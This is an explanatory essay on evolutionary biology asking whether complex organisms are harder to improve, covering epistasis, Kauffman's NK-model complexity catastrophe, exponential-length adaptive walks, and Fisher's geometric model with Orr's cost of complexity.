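# Evolvability and the complexity catastrophe: do organisms become harder to improve as they grow more complex?

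## What complexity, fitness and evolvability mean

Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce heritable variation that natural selection can use to improve it. Evolutionary biologists disagree about what happens to that capacity as organisms become more complex. Some argue that a complex organism, like a complicated machine, is hard to improve because a change that helps one part is likely to disrupt others. Others reply that the parts of organisms are arranged in a way that keeps improvement possible even in very large systems.

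People who study self-improving AI systems care about the answer because such a system also has to change a large, interconnected structure without breaking what already works. The biological limits may apply to AI too if they come from complexity itself, but may not if they exist because mutations arise without regard to whether they help.

### A bacterium with three genes

An organism's genotype is its set of gene variants. Its phenotype is the set of traits that result from those variants, such as cell shape, growth rate or heat tolerance. A mutation is a heritable change in the genotype, often a copying error. Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more descendants become common.

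A hypothetical bacterium with only three genes, each of which comes in two variants, has eight possible genotypes. If small letters stand for the original variants and capitals for the mutated ones, the original strain is abc, and a strain with a mutation in the first gene alone is Abc. The eight genotypes can be placed on the corners of a cube so that each edge joins two that differ by a single mutation. Biologists call such pairs neighbours.

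The fitness of a genotype is its expected reproductive success in a given environment. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many ways modellers quantify this. The simplest is the expected number of surviving offspring. Experimenters working with bacteria often measure fitness by comparing growth rates, and give the starting strain a fitness of 1. The fitness values used here are made up.

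| Genotype | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 1.00 | Abc, abC |
| Abc | 1.05 | none |
| aBc | 0.96 | abc, ABc, aBC |
| abC | 1.04 | aBC |
| ABc | 0.98 | Abc, ABC |
| AbC | 1.01 | Abc, abC, ABC |
| aBC | 1.10 | ABC |
| ABC | 1.20 | none |

A table like this, which gives the fitness of every genotype, is called a fitness landscape. Genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932 and pictured a population as climbing hills.

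Suppose mutations arise one at a time in a population of abc, and selection keeps only those that raise fitness. The population can take either of two first steps. If it takes the mutation in the third gene, it can go on to aBC and then to ABC, the fittest genotype. If it takes the mutation in the first gene, it makes a larger immediate gain but then stops, because Abc is a local peak, a genotype fitter than all its one-mutation neighbours though not necessarily the fittest of all. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes two idealised versions of such a climb. In a random adaptive walk, the population is equally likely to move to any of its fitter neighbours, so half of all abc populations would finish at a fitness of 1.05 and half at 1.20. In a greedy walk, the population always moves to its fittest neighbour, so all of them would finish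 at 1.05.

The trap exists because of epistasis, the dependence of a mutation's effect on which other gene variants are present. On its own, the mutation in the second gene lowers fitness from 1.00 to 0.96. Once the third gene has mutated, the same change raises fitness from 1.04 to 1.10. Geneticists call this reversal sign epistasis, and they call it magnitude epistasis when only the size of the effect changes. A landscape has several peaks only if it contains what *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* (2012) calls reciprocal sign epistasis, in which each of two mutations reverses the effect of the other. The second and third genes behave this way in any strain that already carries A, since either mutation alone lowers the fitness of Abc, but both together raise it to 1.20. Such pairs can also occur in a landscape with a single peak, so finding them in a real organism does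 not prove that its landscape has several.

Experimenters have built real landscapes of about this size in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli* covered combinations of mutations in three genes, *rpoC*, *glpK* and *cyaA*. Each mutation helped on its own, most pairs grew faster than their single mutants, and the triple mutants grew fastest, so a population could keep improving without getting stuck on a lower peak. *The Environment Affects Epistatic Interactions to Alter the Topology* (Flynn, Cooper and colleagues, 2013) reports a single peak among all 32 combinations of the first five helpful mutations to take over a laboratory population, although a mutation tended to add less when the strain was already fit. Selection had already filtered the mutations in both studies, which makes smooth landscapes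 like these more likely.

Mutations that experimenters insert can look much less orderly. Beerenwinkel, Pachter and colleagues (2007), in *Analysis of epistatic interactions and fitness landscapes using a new geometric approach*, reanalysed fitness measurements on *E. coli* strains that carried one or two of nine such mutations. One mutation, labelled y, lowered fitness to 0.564, and another, r, lowered it to 0.981. If the two acted independently, their effects would multiply and the double mutant would have a fitness near 0.55. Its measured fitness was 0.988, so y lowers fitness by over 40 per cent on its own but does not lower it in a strain that already carries r.

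Epistasis concerns how mutations combine, while pleiotropy is the effect of a single mutation or gene on several traits. If the mutation in the first gene thickened the bacterium's wall, it might both improve heat tolerance and slow cell division, and its fitness effect would be the balance of the two. Pleiotropy is universal if every mutation affects every trait. Some of the more pessimistic mathematical results depend on this assumption.

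Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of gene variants, and it is stronger in small populations. Even a helpful new mutation can be lost by chance, because it starts in one individual, which may die before it reproduces. Smith and colleagues recount J. B. S. Haldane's calculation that a mutation with a small advantage *s* escapes early extinction with probability of about 2*s*, given simple assumptions about how offspring numbers vary. The step from abc to abC raises fitness by 4 per cent, so the mutation would vanish roughly 92 times out of 100. Drift can also help a population. Wright thought that drift and migration could carry populations stuck on low peaks across the dips to higher ones. A small population at Abc might drift down to AbC and climb from there to ABC.

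How often helpful mutations arise depends on the distribution of fitness effects, which describes what proportions of new mutations are harmful, neutral or beneficial, and by how much. Two of the three possible mutations help at abc but none does at Abc, and well-adapted organisms are closer to Abc. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* traces the standard view, that most mutations are neutral or harmful and few are beneficial, to work in which researchers let mutations pile up in fruit flies, bacteria and yeast under relaxed selection and watched fitness fall. For a single protein, *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift* puts the harmful share at about 67 per cent of one-letter DNA changes that alter an amino acid. The proportions also differ between species. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies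 phylogenetically across animals* analyses 11 kinds of animal and puts the share of protein-altering mutations that are strongly harmful (costing at least 1 per cent of fitness) at 22 to 47 per cent in mammals, against 0 to 5.4 per cent in insects and birds.

### Why complexity has no single measure

Most people would call a human more complex than a bacterium, but the difference is hard to quantify. One candidate measure from mathematics is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a thing, but no general procedure can compute it. *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* raises a biological difficulty as well, which is that the genome describes the organism only very indirectly. So biologists have mostly measured complexity by counting things instead.

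Genome size was an early measure of complexity, but a poor one. *The calculation of information and organismal complexity* lists up to 120 picograms of DNA in a single set of chromosomes for salamanders and lungfishes, compared with 3.5 for humans. Much of the DNA in large genomes codes for no protein, which suggested counting genes instead, but gene count is little better. The same paper lists about 25,000 genes for humans, 19,500 for a nematode worm and at least 46,000 for rice.

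The number of cell types ranks organisms more intuitively, from one in single-celled bacteria to over 100 in humans according to *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity*. But biologists have no agreed definition of a cell type, and *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity* lists up to two for bacteria. One could also count an organism's parts and the functional relationships between them, as *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* does. This measure is close to what theorists of rugged landscapes mean by complexity, since epistasis is a relationship between parts. However, the count depends on whether a "part" is a gene, a protein or an organ.

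Two green algae show how far the measures of complexity can diverge. *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a single cell. Its relative *Volvox carteri* is a sphere with two cell types, about 2,000 small cells that swim and about 16 large ones, just beneath the surface, that reproduce. *Genomic Analysis of Organismal Complexity in the Multicellular Green Alga Volvox carteri* (Prochnik, Umen and colleagues, 2010) reports 14,520 protein-coding genes in *Volvox* and 14,516 in *Chlamydomonas*. The *Volvox* genome is 17 per cent larger, mainly because it holds more repeated sequence.

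The change was mostly in how the genes were used. Some gene families did grow. *Volvox* has 42 genes for one class of enzymes that act on the material between its cells, where *Chlamydomonas* has 8. But others shrank, and *Gene loss during a transition to multicellularity* (Jiménez-Marín, Rakijas and colleagues, 2023) reports 226 sets of related genes contracting and 176 expanding across six species from this group of algae. In *The Gonium pectorale genome demonstrates co-option of cell cycle regulation*, Hanschen, Marriage and colleagues (2016) took a gene that regulates cell division from *Gonium*, a relative that lives in colonies of 8 or 16 cells, and put it into *Chlamydomonas* cells that lacked their own version. The cells began to form colonies of 2 to 16, although they had no more genes than ordinary *Chlamydomonas*.

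The remaining measure defines organismal complexity as the number of independent traits under selection, regardless of how many parts the organism has. If nearly every mutation that lengthens the left leg also lengthens the right, the two lengths count as about one trait. Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011), in *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, tested this measure on simulated populations of small neural networks, which stood in for chains of genes that regulate one another. They evolved the networks, scoring each on how closely its output matched a target curve. Then they mutated the evolved networks at random and worked out in how many independent directions the output varied. Networks of different sizes, from 4 to 19 nodes, converged on similar complexity when they evolved to match similar curves, and more demanding curves produced greater complexity.

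That is a good argument for the measure, at least in a model where the experimenter controls everything. Oddly, the measure makes an organism's complexity depend on its environment, so the same bacterium is simpler in a warm, constant broth than in soil. It is also hard to apply to a live animal, because independent traits are hard to identify. Still, the best-known theory of the cost of complexity uses this measure, and "organismal complexity" here means the number of independent traits under selection unless a theory defines it differently.

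### Fitness now and improvement later

Evolvability, like complexity, has many definitions, and *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* lists several. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart define it as an organism's capacity to generate heritable variation in phenotype, useful or not. David Houle ties it to the variation already present in a population, which governs the population's immediate response to selection. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg define it as the ability to produce adaptive variants, which is closest to the definition at the start of this section.

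The choice of measure matters even in the three-gene bacterium. If every cell in a population is abC, the population's evolvability is zero by Houle's measure, because the cells are all alike, but considerable by Wagner and Altenberg's, because two further mutations lead to the highest peak. A population made up entirely of Abc is slightly fitter, at 1.05 against 1.04, but no single mutation can improve it. Selection acting on present fitness would favour Abc if the two competed, which is one reason biologists argue over whether natural selection can favour evolvability.

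### Four ways of being hard to improve

A lineage might be "harder to improve" because its fitness rises more slowly, because its fitness stops rising at a lower level, because copying errors undo what selection has built, or because some of its parts become fixed while others can still change. These problems can occur separately. For example, the greedy walk from abc makes the largest first gain available but ends on the lower peak.

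The cost of complexity is H. Allen Orr's result that the rate of adaptation falls as the number of traits rises. When an organism has many traits, a random change is likely to make at least one of them worse. The main reply is based on modularity, which means that an organism's parts form groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak ones between groups. If a mutation in a jaw gene doesn't affect the liver, the total number of traits matters much less.

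In Stuart Kauffman's complexity catastrophe, the local peaks that a population can reach fall toward average fitness as a tightly coupled system grows. Modularity is again a possible remedy, because it loosens the coupling. Another is neutral networks, which are sets of genotypes that have the same phenotype and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift along such a network without losing fitness until it is one mutation away from a fitter genotype. A fourth gene in the bacterium might create a path from Abc to ABC that never lowers fitness, which the three-gene cube does not contain.

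Genetic information is harder to preserve in a longer genome. If copying damages each gene one time in a thousand, 99.7 per cent of the offspring of a three-gene bacterium have no new errors, compared with 37 per cent for a bacterium with 1,000 genes. Above a mutation rate called the error threshold, selection cannot maintain the fittest sequence. The most direct way to ease this limit is to copy genes more accurately.

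Generative entrenchment is the pessimistic theory about which parts can still change. It holds that a feature resists change when many later features depend on it. Gene duplication is one way around this, since a spare copy can vary while the original keeps doing its job. Kirschner and Gerhart point to several more, including weak regulatory linkage, which *Rethinking Causation in Cancer with Evolutionary Developmental Biology* describes as one of several properties that make parts less dependent on one another. The interview *Beyond Darwin* argues that random changes to a machine either do nothing or break it, whereas organisms often survive them and sometimes do better. Theories of selection for evolvability bear on all four questions, because they try to explain why lineages would have such helpful structures.

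The two broad positions are that complexity burdens adaptation and that the structure of organisms relieves the burden, but they do not conflict on every point. The theories of burden measure complexity in different ways. Orr counts traits, Kauffman counts parts and the links between them, the error threshold depends on the length of sequence that selection has to maintain, and entrenchment depends on how much of later development depends on a feature. *Volvox* could therefore carry a far heavier burden than *Chlamydomonas* by one theory and almost the same burden by another. The theories of relief usually dispute the premises rather than the mathematics, above all universal pleiotropy and tight coupling. Biologists can test universal pleiotropy by measuring how many traits a typical mutation affects.

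## Kauffman's complexity catastrophe on rugged landscapes

Three genes were enough to trap a population on a low fitness peak. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, asked what happens to such traps when an organism has many more genes that affect one another's usefulness. Nobody can measure the fitness of every genotype in a large genome, so in the late 1980s Kauffman and several colleagues generated random artificial landscapes and looked for common features. On landscapes where the genes strongly affected one another, they found the complexity catastrophe, in which the peaks a population can reach fall toward average fitness as the number of genes grows.

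### Building an NK landscape

The artificial landscapes come from the NK model, which has two settings. N is the number of genes, each in state 0 or 1. K is the number of other genes that influence each gene's contribution to fitness. K ranges from 0, when the genes act independently, to N − 1, when every gene affects every other.

To build a landscape, a modeller gives each gene K partners, either its nearest neighbours on the chromosome or genes picked at random. The modeller then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the 2^(K+1) possible combinations of states of the gene and its partners. That number is the gene's contribution to fitness whenever the combination occurs. The fitness of a genotype is the average of the contributions of its N genes. A mutation in a gene or any of its partners replaces that gene's contribution with an unrelated random number. Altenberg (1997),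 in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, compares this to pulling a card out of a house of cards.

*Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos* (Kauffman and Johnsen, 1991) gives a small example with three genes (N = 3), where each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of the other two (K = 2).

| Genotype | Gene 1 contributes | Gene 2 contributes | Gene 3 contributes | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
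|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 001, 100 |
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 011 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 | none |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 001, 100, 111 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 100, 111 |
| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | none |

In genotype 000, switching the first gene to 1 increases all three genes' contributions, and fitness rises from 0.47 to 0.83. In 001, the same switch raises the first gene's own contribution from 0.1 to 0.7 but cuts the second gene's from 0.5 to 0.2 and the third's from 0.9 to 0.3, so fitness falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Kauffman calls such clashes conflicting constraints. They give this landscape two peaks, 100 and 111. A population at 000 that happens to mutate its third gene first will climb through 001 and 011 and stop at 111,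 with a fitness of 0.70.

### From one peak to thousands

With K = 0, each gene has a better state regardless of the states of the others, so the landscape has a single peak that a population can reach by improving one gene at a time. A random starting genotype already has about half its genes in the better state, so the climb takes about N/2 steps. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the peak's expected fitness is 2/3 whether the organism has ten genes or ten thousand.

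With K = N − 1, every mutation redraws every gene's fitness contribution, so a genotype's fitness does not predict that of its neighbours. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours. Each of these N + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance that a given genotype is a peak is 1/(N + 1). With 2^N genotypes, the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). This is two for three genes, which happens to match the table, and almost 50,000 for 20 genes.

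With so many peaks, climbs are short. Each step up roughly halves the number of fitter neighbours, and a random adaptive walk lasts about ln N steps, which is two or three for ten genes and about nine for 10,000. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, put the average length of greedy walks at under two steps, since the first step already leads to the best of N random genotypes. They also calculate that a population can reach only a tiny fraction of the peaks from any one starting point.

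The mathematics is harder between the two extremes. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) describes exact calculations for K above 1 as quite involved, and much of what theorists know about intermediate landscapes comes from simulation or approximation.

### Why the peaks sink

Explaining why the peaks are low requires knowing how fitness values are spread, not only how many peaks there are. When K = N − 1, the fitness of each genotype is an average of N unrelated random numbers. A single random number between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.289, but high and low numbers tend to cancel in an average, so the standard deviation of fitness is only 0.289/√N, or 0.091 for ten genes and 0.009 for 1,000. Very fit genotypes therefore become extremely rare as N grows.

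A larger genome also has more neighbours to choose from, but this helps only a little. The best of M draws from a bell-shaped distribution lies roughly √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the mean, or 2.1 for ten draws and 3.7 for 1,000. A hundredfold increase in genes therefore shrinks the spread tenfold but less than doubles the number of standard deviations by which a peak exceeds the mean, so the peaks fall toward 0.5.

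Altenberg gives a more general approximation for the average height of local peaks when K is large:

mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln(K+1) / (K+1))

The mean and standard deviation in the formula are those of a single gene's contribution. For contributions drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives a peak fitness of about 0.70 when K + 1 is 10, 0.59 when it is 100 and 0.53 when it is 1,000. It overestimates peak fitness when K + 1 is small. With ten fully coupled genes (K + 1 = 10), the best of a genotype and its ten neighbours has an average fitness of about 0.64, compared with the formula's 0.70.

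The formula does not include N, the number of genes. If each gene keeps the same few partners, an organism can add genes without lowering its fitness peaks. The review *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* makes the same point. Large organisms face the catastrophe only if the number of partners per gene, K, rises with the number of genes. Simulations in *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model* (2020) are consistent with this. For K above 6, the peaks were significantly lower with 20 genes than with 100, where each gene's K partners make up a much smaller share of the genome.

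A little coupling can raise the fitness peaks. With K = 0, each gene has two possible contributions, and the better one averages 0.67. With K = 1 it has four, the best of which averages 0.80, and with K = 2 it has eight, the best of which averages 0.89. The genes cannot all make their best contributions at once, because the state that is best for one gene may lower the contribution of another. But while K is small, these conflicts are few, and the benefit of having more possible contributions outweighs them. In Kauffman's simulations, the typical peak first rises above its K = 0 level and falls only as K grows further.

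On a fully coupled landscape, the fittest genotype's fitness stays near 0.8 in large genomes rather than falling to 0.5, because it is the best of 2^N genotypes, while an ordinary peak is the best of only N + 1. Good designs therefore exist on these landscapes, but a population that moves only uphill, one mutation at a time, has almost no chance of finding them.

### Evolving gene networks

Kauffman and Levin looked for the effect in simulated gene networks. Each gene was on or off, and two other genes, chosen at random, determined its next state by a random rule such as "on if either input is on". A network like this eventually settles into a repeating cycle of states, which Kauffman interprets as a type of cell. They picked a target pattern of active and inactive genes, and scored each network by the share of genes that matched the target in the closest state in any of its cycles. Every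 generation they kept the best network, made 19 mutants of it by rewiring half of its connections, and passed on the best of the 20.

Networks with 20 genes reached an average fitness of 0.88 after 100 generations. Those with 50 genes reached 0.77, and those with 100 genes reached 0.67. An unselected network would average 0.5.

The decline is real, but it is weak evidence about ordinary evolution. Rewiring half a network at once is a long jump across the landscape, and it produces something close to a random network. Over 100 generations the procedure tries 1,900 mutants. Generating 1,900 on-off patterns by coin toss and keeping the closest match to a target would give scores of about 0.86, 0.74 and 0.67 for the three sizes, nearly the same as those of the evolved networks. The decline therefore mostly reflects how rare close matches to a long pattern are. Kauffman and Levin also ran versions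 that changed only one, two or five connections at a time in networks of 50 genes. Fitness rose quickly and then stalled well short of a perfect match, which none of their many runs reached. These runs are better evidence that evolution by small changes gets stuck, but they don't show that larger networks get stuck at lower fitness.

Kauffman inferred from these results that some of the order biologists would normally credit to selection may not be due to it. Random networks with two inputs per gene are orderly without any selection. They have a limited number of cell types, the types resemble one another, and each can switch directly into only a few others, as in real animals and plants. If selection cannot pull a complex system far from the average of its class, and the average member is already orderly, the order may persist, in Kauffman and Levin's words, "because selection is unable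 to avoid it".

They propose this as a possibility, and it requires both that the average network is orderly and that selection cannot pull a system far from that average. The simulations give some support to the first premise. The second depends on how tightly genes are coupled in their effects on fitness, which the simulations did not vary. A gene with only two regulatory inputs may still have effects on fitness that depend on hundreds of other genes, so sparse wiring does not show how tight this coupling is. We would also expect real cells to resemble random networks if selection happened to favour the same kind of order.

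### How much depends on the model

Kauffman and Levin concede that landscapes can escape their result if neighbours have suitably similar fitness. They also describe a second limit, in which steady mutation pulls a population off peaks it could otherwise hold. Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999), in *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model*, argue that the catastrophe follows from the NK model's mathematical assumptions and is not inevitable in evolution. They use analysis and simulations to show that relaxing any one of those assumptions makes the catastrophe milder, so evolution might produce fit genomes even with a lot of epistasis.

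The catastrophe requires both ruggedness and a large number of small, unrelated fitness contributions that average out. Without the averaging, a modeller would draw each genotype's fitness directly, as a single random number between 0 and 1. The landscape would be exactly as rugged as before, with the same 2^N/(N + 1) expected peaks. But the best of N + 1 such numbers averages (N + 1)/(N + 2), so the expected fitness of a peak would be 0.99 for 100 genes and would approach the maximum of 1 as the number of genes grew.

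Averaging the contributions also obscures the total gain in fitness. If fitness were their sum, a fully coupled organism with ten genes would peak about 2 units above an average of 5 by Altenberg's formula, and one with 1,000 genes would peak about 34 units above an average of 500. The larger organism would gain far more in total, but a smaller share of the possible gain. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on what the extra genes are for, which the model doesn't represent.

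Biologists have most reason to doubt the assumption that genes' interaction partners and fitness contributions are random. In real genomes, selection has influenced which genes were kept. When Altenberg built landscapes by adding genes one at a time and keeping only those that raised fitness, the peaks were several standard deviations higher than those of ordinary NK landscapes with the same pattern of interactions.

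Another approach is to change the search method and leave the landscape as it is. In *Overcoming Complexity Catastrophe*, Chanda and Yayavaram (2021) divided 20 genes into four or six groups and flipped one gene at a time. They accepted a flip if it raised the combined contribution of that gene's group, even if it lowered the fitness of the whole genotype, and they kept track of the best genotype found. Averaged over 10,000 landscapes, the fitness reached by ordinary hill climbing fell by about 8 per cent between K = 3 and K = 19, while the fitness reached by the new method fell by about 1 per cent. The new method did worse than hill climbing when K was low, because it ran out of moves early.

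Part of the gain comes from looking at more genotypes. On a fully coupled landscape of 20 genes, a typical peak has a fitness of about 0.62, and the best of 1,000 genotypes picked at random has about 0.7. A search that continues past the first peak and keeps a record of the best genotype found will therefore do well without a sophisticated strategy. An engineer can search this way, but a natural population has more trouble because it has no record of a fitter genotype that it has since lost, and selection acts against the temporary drops in fitness needed to leave a peak.

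### When even a local peak is out of reach

The concern so far has been that populations stop climbing too soon, but on some landscapes the climb to the nearest peak can take longer than any population has. Kaznatcheev (2013) showed this in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*. Wright had assumed in 1932 that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak, which is true on random landscapes, where climbs take about ln N steps.

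Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as N² or N³. If the number grows like 2^N, it soon becomes impractically large. Kaznatcheev proved that some NK landscapes with K as low as 2 have starting genotypes from which every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2^(cN) steps, for some positive constant c. A population starting there faces a climb at least this long whichever helpful mutation it takes at each step.

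Kaznatcheev's proof translates weighted 2SAT into a fitness landscape. Weighted 2SAT is a puzzle about setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy weighted conditions, each involving two variables. In the translation, each variable becomes a gene, and so does each condition. A condition gene's contribution to fitness depends on the two variables involved, so K = 2 is enough. Uphill paths on the landscape then match step-by-step improvements in the puzzle, which computer scientists already knew could be exponentially long. The translation also implies that, if a widely believed but unproved conjecture in computer science holds, no efficient process can find a local peak on every landscape with K = 2, including evolution with sex, drift or large mutations.

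Reaching a peak can be hard even when the landscape has only one. Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem about optimisation algorithms to landscapes without reciprocal sign epistasis, which have a single peak. From any genotype on such a landscape, an uphill path leads to the peak by changing each wrong gene exactly once. But on some of these landscapes, a random adaptive walk almost always misses the short paths, and the number of steps it takes grows exponentially with the cube root of N. *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints* (2025) shows that greedy walks can also take exponentially long on single-peaked landscapes, even when each gene interacts with few others.

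A climb can have more steps than there are genes because a mutation that helps now may be worth reversing later. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) constructs landscapes in which genes interact only in pairs. Five genes allow an uphill path of 11 steps, and each further block of four genes makes the population repeat the whole earlier climb and adds nine steps. With 41 genes the path has 10,231 steps. With 241 genes it would have about 10^19, so a population that made one step every second would need many times the age of the universe to finish. The construction guarantees only that one such path exists, and a population might find a shorter one. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) constructs sparsely connected landscapes on which every uphill path from a suitable start is exponentially long.

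Mathematicians designed these landscapes to be hard, and nobody knows whether nature contains any like them. Kaznatcheev defends studying worst cases by arguing that biologists have no good reason to prefer one random distribution of landscapes over another. That's fair, but the constructions can depend on tiny fitness advantages. In the 2026 construction, interaction strengths grow as powers of 11 from block to block, so after ten blocks the largest are over a billion times the smallest. In a real population, drift would swamp the smallest advantages, and the population would not follow the path.

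The evidence that real populations do reach peaks is not strong either. Kauffman and Levin's best case was the immune system, in which cells mutate their antibody genes and the cells with the best-fitting antibodies multiply. The relevant stretch of gene has about 1,000 possible single-letter changes. Their theory predicts at most about ten improvements before it reaches a peak, and mature antibodies typically carry six to eight. Kaznatcheev replies that nobody tested all the neighbours of those antibodies to check that the antibodies were at peaks. The immune system also raises the mutation rate in these genes about a millionfold, which suggests that evolution has shaped this landscape to be unusually easy to climb.

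Kaznatcheev cites *E. coli* populations that were still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment, but allows that they may have been moving between easy peaks. Kaznatcheev's *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* also predicts that on a hard landscape, the advantage of the best available mutation must decline as a power law, which is slower than the exponential decline expected when a population is closing in on a peak. Long experiments have found a pattern of that kind. This is suggestive, but any landscape with an endless supply of ever smaller improvements would produce the same pattern.

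If hard landscapes are common, complexity has nearly the opposite effect from the one Kauffman described. In his catastrophe, a population soon gets stuck on a mediocre peak. On a hard landscape, it may never reach a peak, so a helpful mutation is always available even if the environment never changes. Kaznatcheev therefore suggests that biologists describe organisms as "adapting to" their surroundings rather than "adapted for" them.

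## Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity

On Kauffman's landscapes, populations stop improving early because there are so many low peaks. The cost of complexity appears even on a landscape with a single peak. The idea comes from a model that Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, sketched in 1930, in which a random change is less likely to improve an organism when more of its traits have to be right at once. Biologists made little use of the model until the 1990s, according to *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014). In 2000, Orr used it to show that complexity slows adaptation more than Fisher's own analysis suggested.

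### A random step in many dimensions

In the model, an organism has n independent traits, such as the thickness of a cell wall or the amount of an enzyme. An organism with two traits is a point on a flat map, one with three is a point in a room, and one with n is a point in n-dimensional space, which follows the same geometry. The optimum is the point where every trait has its best value. Fitness depends only on the organism's distance z from the optimum and falls as z grows.

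A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum. A very small step has an almost even chance of helping. A step longer than 2z, where z is the organism's starting distance from the optimum, never helps.

Fisher compared this to adjusting a microscope that is already in focus. Large random changes to the position, angle and curvature of the lenses will almost certainly blur the image. But if the changes are much smaller than any the maker would make on purpose, the chance of a sharper image is close to one half.

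When there are many traits, the chance that a mutation helps is approximately

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. arzwa (2021), in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity*, a set of notes on the derivation, finds the bell curve a very good approximation from about ten traits upwards.

The √n arises because a random step is spread across n dimensions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the step's n components add up to r², so each square averages r²/n and a typical component is about r/√n. Only the component that points at the optimum brings the organism closer. Nearly all of the step is sideways, and a sideways step of length r takes the organism about r²/2z farther from the optimum. A mutation helps only if its component toward the optimum is larger than this loss.

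Suppose z is 1 and r is 0.2, so the sideways loss is 0.02 however many traits there are. With two traits, 47 per cent of mutations of this size help. With 25 traits, the typical movement toward or away from the optimum is 0.04, and about 31 per cent help. With 100 traits, the typical movement is 0.02, which just offsets the loss if it is toward the optimum, and 16 per cent help. With 400 traits, the typical movement is 0.01, so a mutation must move twice that far toward the optimum to offset the loss, and only 2 per cent help.

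The same formula implies that improvement gets harder as the organism nears the optimum. If the organism with 100 traits halves its distance to the optimum, the share of mutations of the same size that are helpful drops from 16 to 2 per cent. Experiments support this part of the model. Tenaillon cites work on viruses that infect bacteria, where up to 20 per cent of mutations were helpful in very unfit strains, but researchers detected none in very fit strains.

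### From helpful mutations to the speed of adaptation

Fisher concluded that complex organisms adapt by very small steps, because large ones rarely help. The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out in 1983 that Fisher had overlooked genetic drift. A helpful mutation's chance of surviving drift is only about twice its selective advantage, so drift eliminates most of the small improvements that Fisher thought adaptation relied on.

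Suppose fitness is e^(−z²/2), a common choice in these models, where z is the distance from the optimum, and an organism with 100 traits is at distance 1. Of 10,000 mutations of size 0.02, about 4,600 help but only about 14 spread through the population. At size 0.2, about 1,600 help and 33 spread. At size 0.6, about 14 help and on average fewer than one spreads. Mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to adaptation, as Kimura argued.

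Orr then calculated how fast adaptation proceeds, assuming that each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises and that harmful mutations never spread. The average progress per mutation is the chance that a mutation helps, multiplied by the chance that a helpful mutation spreads and by the average distance gained when one does. The table gives these values for mutations of size 0.2 in a population at distance 1 from the optimum, where fitness is 61 per cent of its maximum.

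| Number of traits | Mutations that help | Helpful mutations that spread | Average gain when one spreads | Speed relative to 25 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 5.1% | 0.042 | 1 |
| 100 | 16% | 2.1% | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 2.3% | 0.75% | 0.007 | 0.002 |

All three factors shrink as traits are added, which Tenaillon calls a triple cost of complexity. Fisher showed this for the first factor. The second shrinks because a mutation's advantage is roughly z times the distance it gains, and that distance is a small multiple of r/√n. A helpful mutation is therefore a smaller improvement in a complex organism, and drift is more likely to remove it. The third factor shrinks because even the mutations that spread carry the population less far.

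Multiplying the factors gives a speed of approximately

(2r²z / n) × M(x), where x = r√n / 2z

The 1/n is the product of two factors of 1/√n, one from the chance of spreading and one from the distance gained. M(x) equals one half for extremely small mutations and falls toward zero as x rises, and adding traits raises x. The speed therefore falls as 1/n at best, when mutations are so small that nearly half of them help whatever the number of traits. With larger mutations, it falls faster.

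Complex organisms would still adapt more slowly even if their mutations were smaller. Progress is fastest with mutations for which x is just under 1, so the best mutation size is proportional to 1/√n. Putting that size into the formula gives a top speed that falls as 1/n². Doubling the number of traits therefore cuts the top speed to a quarter, even if every organism's mutations are of the ideal size.

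The formula measures time in mutations, so comparisons between species also depend on how many mutations each has per generation. If an organism with twice as many traits also had twice as many mutations per generation, the extra mutations would cancel the 1/n and leave only the decline in M(x). The model also omits any benefits of complexity itself. For example, an animal with eyes may adapt more slowly than one without and still leave more offspring.

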